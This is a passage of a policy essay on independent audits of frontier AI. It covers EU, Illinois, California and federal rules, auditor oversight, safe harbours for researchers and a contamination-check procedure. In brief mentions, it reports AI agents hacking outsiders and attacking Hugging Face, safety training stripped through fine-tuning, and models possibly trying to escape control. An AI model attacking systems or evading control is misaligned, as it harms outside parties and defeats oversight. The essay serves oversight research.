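The most direct way to check an evaluator is to have a second team repeat some of its work with the same access. For METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, the second team would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he urged it to do so next time.

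Agreement between two reviewers is stronger evidence if neither has seen the other's work. Anthropic published two reviews of its 2025 sabotage report, one from an internal team and one from METR, but METR had read a draft of the internal review.

Reviewers can also agree by chance. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded in the 2025 report and mostly agreed with the other two. If two reviewers each accept 90 per cent of claims at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

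> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agreed on 85 per cent of claims, κ would be 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A comparison is more informative if the organiser includes some claims it knows to be false.

Evaluators' disclosures about themselves help, but readers have to trust that they are complete. In August, METR (2026) reported that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Evaluators should also disclose personal ties in each report those ties could affect. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. When METR reports on OpenAI, it should therefore state whether she took part.

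### An auditor of auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit listed companies' finances. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The board registers these firms, sets their standards and inspects a selection of their audits. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for frontier AI. The government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them legitimacy. The nonprofit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and would have to adapt as fast as the private sector. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are.

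Inspectors could do the most good where secrecy prevents anyone else from checking an audit. If they could read METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, they could check whether the evidence supports the public conclusions without revealing that evidence. They would have to examine a fair number of audits to catch careless work. Suppose evaluators complete 120 assessments a year, as in the earlier staffing estimate, and one careless firm does six of them. If inspectors examined 12 at random, they would have a 48 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six. Examining 24 would raise the chance to 75 per cent.

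Standards can also encourage evaluators to tick boxes instead of looking for danger. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified, and many still filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues, who share this worry, would standardise the audit process but let auditors choose their methods, define their own measures and criteria, and change the scope when they find something unexpected. They would also protect the criteria against gaming. This should make box-ticking harder, but inspectors would have more judgements to assess and fewer fixed rules to enforce.

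Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement.

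An oversight board could penalise an evaluator for concealing a refusal of access, misreporting a survey or leaving out an expiry condition, even if nobody knew the right evaluation method. It couldn't fail an evaluator for using the wrong method in that case, so it should start with rules against these reporting failures and require particular tests only after evaluators have shown that the tests work, for example by using them to find planted faults.

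## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring developers of frontier models to undergo regular independent audits, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose whether outsiders took part in their testing, so a developer can comply by reporting that none did. The EU's AI Act lets developers test their own models, but developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to bring in outside evaluators. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will use outside evaluators, but nobody can enforce that promise in court.

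### The EU: outside tests before release

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not generally require an outside audit, so the developer's own staff can do all the testing, but the model's technical documentation must describe any adversarial testing done by outsiders.

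The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. One that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this in another way. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it internally. There are two exceptions:

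1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has already passed a full risk assessment. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, and have no known feature likely to increase the risk.
2. The developer searches early but can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

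If a developer cannot find an outside evaluator, it may still release the model. It must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of an outside evaluator in its Model Report to the AI Office. This exception stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but it lets the developer decide how much the missing evidence matters. Evaluators may also turn down a job because it offers too little time or no right to publish, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms the developer offered as well as the dates of its search.

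Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, so they can look for problems that earlier tests missed. This access covers the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. Developers update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive material.

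Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model if those documents don't settle whether the developer complies or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an interface or to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access for an evaluation is enough to be fined. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

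The Code's main weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluator. An evaluation ordered by the Commission avoids this problem, but it happens only if the Commission decides to order one, whereas the Code requires outside tests for each new model that doesn't qualify for an exception.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own rules

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in summer 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

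Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, protects its model weights and manages risks from internal use. The audit doesn't cover the separate duty to report safety incidents.

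The developer writes the framework and sets its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company complies fully even if its thresholds are too lax. The Act makes this more likely by penalising developers that break their own frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break. Outsiders can criticise the published framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether its thresholds are safe.

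The Act's rules on independence would exclude some firms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so Meta could not hire Scale AI, which it part-owns. It is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and Accenture helps sell Claude but may not own any of Anthropic. The developer can pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The developer also still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, which were two of the main problems with Gujarat's pollution audits.

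The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor might argue that it needs to test the model to find out whether the developer applies the safeguards it describes, but including a right to test in the contract would be safer.

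Employees may also hesitate to speak to the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include outside auditors.

The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods used, and name the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state also gets the redacted copy, but the Act gives it no express right to the full report. Officials may therefore depend on the developer's explanation to judge whether a redaction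 hides a serious problem.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Illinois attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The example evaluation in the section on costs would cost $772,500, about three-quarters of the maximum first penalty. The fine alone is a weak reason to comply, so compliance depends largely on whether customers and investors would care that a company had skipped its audit.

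### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose in a published report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

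New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalties in the bill legislators passed in 2025 from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

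California has since passed two laws about the auditors themselves, both signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency designates qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation. The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. Designated organisations report each year on their methods and funding, and the agency must set out how it would suspend or remove them.

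The law could still give developers a reason to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to the scheme's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have gone further by making courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop that presumption while evaluators still disagree about which tests work.

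AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that auditors must have no interests that would impair their objectivity. Those that break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. The signed law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. It lacks the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend, though an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it.

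### Washington: a bill and a promise

The FRONTIER Act would make audits mandatory nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports. The government would license competing evaluators and could revoke a licence if an evaluator's work proved poor, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for such licences. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

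The White House Accord on Super Intelligence already applies, but only as a pledge. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
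- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The Accord sets no timetable for the outside assessments. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

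OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators partly as a way to meet this pledge, so the Accord may already have had some effect. It could also gain some indirect legal weight from the Illinois law, which from January 2027 bars the developers it covers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could ignore the Accord without breaking any law, but it might violate the Illinois law if it falsely claimed to have had an outside assessment.

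### One developer in Illinois, California and the EU

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, has signed the EU's Code and releases four major models a year. It would owe the following:

- In the EU, it already has to arrange outside tests of each new model for each systemic risk, unless an exception applies. It must send the AI Office a Model Report and give outside evaluators access after release.
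- In California, it already has to publish a safety framework and state how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use.
- In Illinois, from 1 January 2027, it must file a disclosure statement, pay a fee and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish a framework and hire an auditor every year.

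One audit could not meet all these duties. The Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance once a year and might never test a model. The EU's Code requires tests of particular models before release, up to four times a year in this example. California requires no audit, so the developer only has to describe the outside work accurately.

The developer also can't offer its EU evaluations in place of the Illinois audit. Illinois accepts compliance with other rules only if they are federal and include audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed it. The Accord would not qualify, because it has no rules on incident reporting.

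The developer can still avoid doing the same work twice. The EU evaluators' reports would help the Illinois auditor check whether the developer had used outside evaluators as its framework describes. Both contracts should allow those reports to be shared. The developer should also hire a different organisation for the Illinois audit so that the auditor doesn't have to judge its own earlier work. From 2029, the auditor may also need to register in California if its work falls under AB 1405.

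This developer could face a penalty of up to $60 million for breaching the AI Act, but only up to $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of its revenue, for skipping its first Illinois audit.

### The case for and against mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits mainly argue that the public shouldn't have to take a company's word about its own safety. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition argued for AB 1405 at a committee hearing by comparing AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on, according to Citizen Portal. A legal duty also covers companies that would never volunteer for an audit, which may be the ones that most need one.

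The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" at the same hearing. Its representative, Laura Bennett, said the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would lead to poor audits and distrust. She was right that standards were lacking. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on what those are for frontier models. California legislators have since partly met the objection by moving the start of the registry from 2027 to 2029, a year after the criteria under SB 813 are due.

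The lack of standards is a stronger argument against requiring particular tests than against requiring audits, since an auditor can already check whether a company kept its own promises. Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write detailed rules into law, and wants licensed evaluators to compete and improve their methods. Competition would help only if evaluators gained more business by finding problems than by pleasing developers, so the government would have to use its power to revoke licences. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

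Lawmakers also disagree about whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. Obernolte and his co-sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in Illinois and New York. An earlier and broader federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that it angered labour unions and consumer advocates. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a statement from his office that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

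A national law would be an improvement if its audits were at least as strict as those in Illinois and began before the state's requirement lapsed. Otherwise, it could remove the only audit requirement that frontier developers face in the United States.

OpenAI supports the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The signatories of the Accord also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They would find it hard to argue that a law requiring outside assessments was unreasonable in principle, because they have publicly promised such assessments. They could still object to its terms on access, publication and who chooses the auditor, which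 largely determine what an audit can find.

| Instrument and status | Who is covered | Outside check and frequency | Access | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk | No routine audit; the Commission can order an evaluation | Interface or source code, on the Commission's request | No duty to publish evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
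| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter; voluntary | Signatories with such models | Independent tests of each new model, with two exceptions | Adequate access for the tests; some free access after release | At most a summary of the Model Report | None of its own; AI Act fines if the developer breaches the Act |
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Yearly compliance audit by a firm the developer hires | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
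| California SB 53; in force | Same thresholds as Illinois | None; duty to disclose outsiders' involvement | Not applicable | Framework and a report for each new model | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813; signed, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors that seek designation | None required | Not applicable | The agency's criteria | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405; signed, registry due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors that conduct covered audits | None required | Not applicable | Registered auditors' details | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
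| New York RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | None; disclosure only | Not applicable | Framework and a report for each new model | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act; federal bill introduced 23 July 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Audits by licensed evaluators | None unless enacted | Nothing unless enacted | None unless enacted |
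| White House Accord; signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Promised outside assessment, with no set frequency | Not specified | No promise to publish | None |

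## How firms, academics and regulators can divide the work

The laws and pledges in the previous section require outside checks but give little detail about who should write the tests, keep them secret or decide what a result means. Whoever leads one of these tasks needs the knowledge to do it, access to the evidence, a reason to be strict and the authority to compel cooperation. No group has all four. Developers know their models best and control access to them, but they gain from a favourable result. Academics can build their reputations by finding faults but see little confidential evidence. Regulators can compel a developer to cooperate but employ few people who can test a frontier model.

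| Task | Who has the knowledge | Who has the access | Who has reason to be strict | Who has the authority | Suggested lead, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Security agencies, subject experts | Governments, for classified information | Governments | Governments | State institute, because it can use secret intelligence |
| Writing tests | Evaluators, academics | Anyone, for most tasks | Evaluators, academics | Regulator, if the law requires tests | Evaluators and academics, so that developers don't set their own exam |
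| Keeping secret questions | Benchmark maintainers, universities | Whoever writes them | A custodian whose reputation depends on secrecy | The custodian, by contract | A university or public body that takes no money from developers |
| Contamination checks | Developer | Developer | Evaluators, customers | Regulator | Developer searches and an evaluator verifies, because only the developer holds the data |
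| Running tests | Developer, evaluators | Developer; evaluators by agreement | Evaluators | Regulator, in the EU | Evaluator, with help from the developer's engineers |
| Judging results | Evaluators, subject experts | Whoever saw the full evidence | Evaluators, the public | Regulator, on what is acceptable | Evaluator for the finding, regulator for the threshold |
| Publication | Evaluator | Evaluator, subject to redaction | Academics, journalists | Mostly the developer, by contract | Evaluator, with an outside body to settle disputed redactions |
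| Enforcement | Regulator | Regulator, through legal demands | Governments, in most cases | Regulator, courts | Regulator, because nobody else can impose a penalty |

The people who estimate a model's risks should not also decide which risks are acceptable. An evaluator can estimate how often a model would break into a company network, but whether that rate is acceptable is a political question, because most of the people at risk are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. Developers now mostly set the thresholds for acceptable risk themselves. The AI Security Institute is also working on thresholds and thinks governments have a significant role in setting them, a role that 27 countries and the EU recognised at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

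Before the institute gets access to a model, it writes down its methods, scoring rules and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. This practice would help keep the two decisions apart. If a regulator attached a consequence to each possible result at that stage, a developer couldn't argue for a different threshold after seeing its score.

### Four proposals for sharing responsibility

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to audit AI models under public oversight. They think it would be risky to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. This would create demand for audits even without a general audit law.

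Auditors may come to serve the companies they check, a danger known as capture. The strongest protection Brundage and colleagues propose is an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but this threat works only if another auditor can take over the work. Some specialisms have only one or two evaluators, so the body would hesitate to remove one if that could leave nobody to test for deception or biological risk. Until the field grows, fines and published inspection reports would be more credible penalties. The body should also recruit inspectors from financial auditing and nuclear safety, because AI evaluation is such a small field that inspectors drawn from it would be judging their friends.

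A government could instead make its own institute the lead tester, which would stop developers from choosing and paying their examiners. Britain's AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators can use national security information, and that repeated testing lets a government track for itself how capabilities are changing. But few people have the necessary expertise. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, while examining five questions about every major release would take about 240 people.

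Even a large state institute depends on what developers know. The British institute asks for regular technical discussions with the company staff most experienced in evaluating the model, covering their elicitation methods and internal results. This is sensible, but a state tester that relied entirely on these discussions would partly be repeating the developer's view. State institutes should lead the testing where they have knowledge nobody else has, and commission others to do the rest.

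The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) as a complement to internal safety work, which would remain central. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Internal teams know their systems deeply, and few outsiders combine skill at elicitation with knowledge of a field such as biology. The Forum therefore sensibly suggests that outsiders who repeat tests concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

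However, the developer decides when to bring outsiders in and gives them "only the minimum information necessary". The Frontier Model Forum even counts a developer's own staff as suitable for open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised such arrangements at an October 2024 workshop, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey, described earlier, found that the survey hinted at the expected answer and that Anthropic followed up only with people who gave a more worrying one. METR found these problems because Anthropic had invited a review, and a less open company could have declined one.

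A regulator could close this gap by deciding in advance which results need an outside check. If the threshold for a dangerous capability were a success rate of 5 per cent, for example, any internal result above 2 per cent could go to an evaluator that the developer didn't choose.

Many academics favour a fourth approach, in which the law protects anyone who studies a public model in good faith, with or without the developer's approval. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. Open research can find problems that nobody thought to commission a test for, but it can't examine evidence that only developers hold. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model, which outside researchers could not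 have tested even with legal protection.

These proposals are compatible on most tasks, but they conflict over who decides whether an outside test happens. The regulator should decide, because a developer has the most reason to avoid the tests it expects to fail.

### What universities supply, and what stops them

Universities do much of the field's research on measurement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists faults that outside researchers found in released models. For example, safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and customers could use the developer's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training without the developer noticing. Universities also build benchmarks, such as Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, and train people whom evaluators and developers later hire.

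Academics are also freer to publish bad news. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. In its risk report, by contrast, METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 criteria, made some others stricter and assessed a different set of companies. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 to seven, so the researchers compiled reports for the other six companies in 2025 from public information. Academics don't need a company's permission to publish a low score, but they can't make it answer questions the following year.

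Universities have conflicts of interest too. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this, states that the scores were final before he started, and names the colleague who reviewed his work.

Cost stops academics from running many of the tests that matter most. A university group can afford to run ordinary benchmarks, but probably not a test as long as the network-intrusion one. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 developers disclosed a scheme that gives outsiders free use of their models: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer. Free use helps, but the developer can choose who gets it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Their evidence came from informal discussions with other researchers, so it can't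 show how common this was.

Researchers can also lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. It gave no warning or reason, and the lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars. Some researchers respond by choosing less sensitive topics. Others study models with downloadable weights, which they can test without an account. As a result, the models and risks that academics study most may not be the most dangerous ones.

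In the United States, a developer might sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

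Academic work is also slow. The transparency index took a year to produce, and its December grades were for models that had been the companies' flagships in May. Universities are therefore better placed to supply methods and check other people's work than to judge a model before its release.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds. With a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers and waives any terms of service that would prohibit their work. With a technical safe harbour, the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, has an independent party review access requests, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or reading their data, report flaws promptly,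 and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Someone other than the developer has to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved this judgement for themselves, so researchers had no assurance of protection if their findings embarrassed the company.

One objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. A legal safe harbour handles this fairly well because anyone who relied on it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. A technical safe harbour is harder to run because the developer sees only dangerous requests and must decide quickly whether to block them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own account, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar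 role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Researchers without an institution would still need a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the standard.

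Developers' protections for researchers are uneven. OpenAI invites good-faith research into vulnerabilities and pays for some reports. IBM's safe-harbour policy (2025) covers research into security flaws. The table combines these policies with CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's terms, studies by Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Wan and colleagues (2025), and the survey of reporting channels in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

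| Developer | Protection or channel | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since 2024, a safe harbour that includes academic research on model safety; separate forms for vulnerabilities and harmful content | Some ambiguity about what it covers; no anonymous reports |
| Anthropic | Disclosure policy for good-faith security research; accepts anonymous reports | Work must be for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability; researchers must not disclose a vulnerability without notice from Anthropic |
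| Google | Rewards for reports of AI vulnerabilities | Accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack; no anonymous reports |
| IBM | Safe harbour since February 2025 | Defined for security flaws |
| Meta | Safe harbour, as of 2024 | Security research only, at Meta's sole discretion |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | No points in the 2025 index for a safe harbour, a disclosure policy or a bug bounty | – |

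OpenAI's safe harbour is the only one in the table that expressly includes safety research. Under the others, someone who shows that a model encourages self-harm may have less protection than someone who shows that it leaks passwords. Companies can't protect researchers from criminal charges, so governments would have to do that. Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to offer safe harbours to auditors and researchers, but only to those who follow established best practices, so a careless auditor would still be liable for the harm it caused.

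### Reporting a flaw that several models share

In software security, a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Coordinated flaw disclosure applies this practice to AI and widens it to cover harmful behaviour that isn't a security vulnerability. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who presented one version at the 2024 workshop, would add a process for settling disputes, since people often disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a flaw.

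Researchers who find a flaw also often don't know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the workshop that a flaw in a model's interface affects every company whose product uses it. A prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models. The FLARE-AI researchers surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A researcher who wants to warn five developers may therefore have to fill in five forms, each with different questions. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

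The researchers built FLARE-AI, a shared form, to fix this. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. It doesn't store reports centrally, and the reporter decides who, if anyone, receives them. It asks at the start whether the case involves child sexual abuse material and directs those reports elsewhere, because sending such evidence could itself be a crime.

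Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and telling more people about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. Evaluators would still benefit from a shared channel. An evaluator that finds a fault under contract with one developer may have good reason to think other developers' models share it, so its contract should let it warn those developers.

### A contamination check, step by step

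The check for contamination needs all the groups, because only the developer can search its training data and nobody else has reason to take its word for the result. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. One way to divide the work would be:

1. The regulator requires a search of all training data before each major release.
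2. A university writes 1,000 matched questions. It gives 500 to the evaluator as a working set and keeps the other 500 secret.
3. The evaluator plants decoys in the developer's archive of training data. These resemble the test questions but aren't part of the test, so planting them gives nothing away. The model has already finished training, so it never sees them.
4. The developer searches the archive for the working set and the decoys together, without knowing which are which.
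5. The evaluator counts how many decoys the search found.
6. The university runs its secret questions once and compares the model's score with its score on the working set.

Suppose the evaluator plants 60 decoys of each of three kinds:

| Kind of copy | Decoys found | Share caught | Real copies found | Estimated real copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60 of 60 | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| Reworded | 45 of 60 | 75% | 30 | 40 |
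| Translated | 12 of 60 | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 117 of 180 | 65% | 44 | 62 |

Without the decoys, the developer could honestly report 44 copies and miss about 18 more. The estimates are rough. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone puts the number of reworded copies between about 36 and 48. The secret questions provide a second check that doesn't depend on the search. If the model does much better on the working set than on the secret questions, the search may have missed something.

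The developer could undermine the check by leaving data out of the archive. If it left out the exercises that other models wrote, for example, the search would still find plenty of decoys but miss every real copy in those exercises. The evaluator should therefore compare the amount of data searched with the amount recorded in the training logs. If the logs record 20 trillion tokens and the search covered 17 trillion, 15 per cent of the data went unsearched. This comparison depends on the logs being accurate.

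Even an honest developer may refuse to give outsiders access to the archive. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and a detailed record of a search could help plaintiffs. The regulator may have to let the evaluator publish counts while keeping the matching documents confidential. Outside access is possible in principle, since IBM scored a point in the index for giving a third party direct access to its data. But IBM's model was small, costing about $10 million to build, and IBM didn't disclose the overlap either.

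The university could also fail, because its secret questions would be of little use if a developer owned them, as OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath, or hired the staff who wrote them. The questions also reach the developer's servers when the model answers them, so the university has to replace the set after each use.

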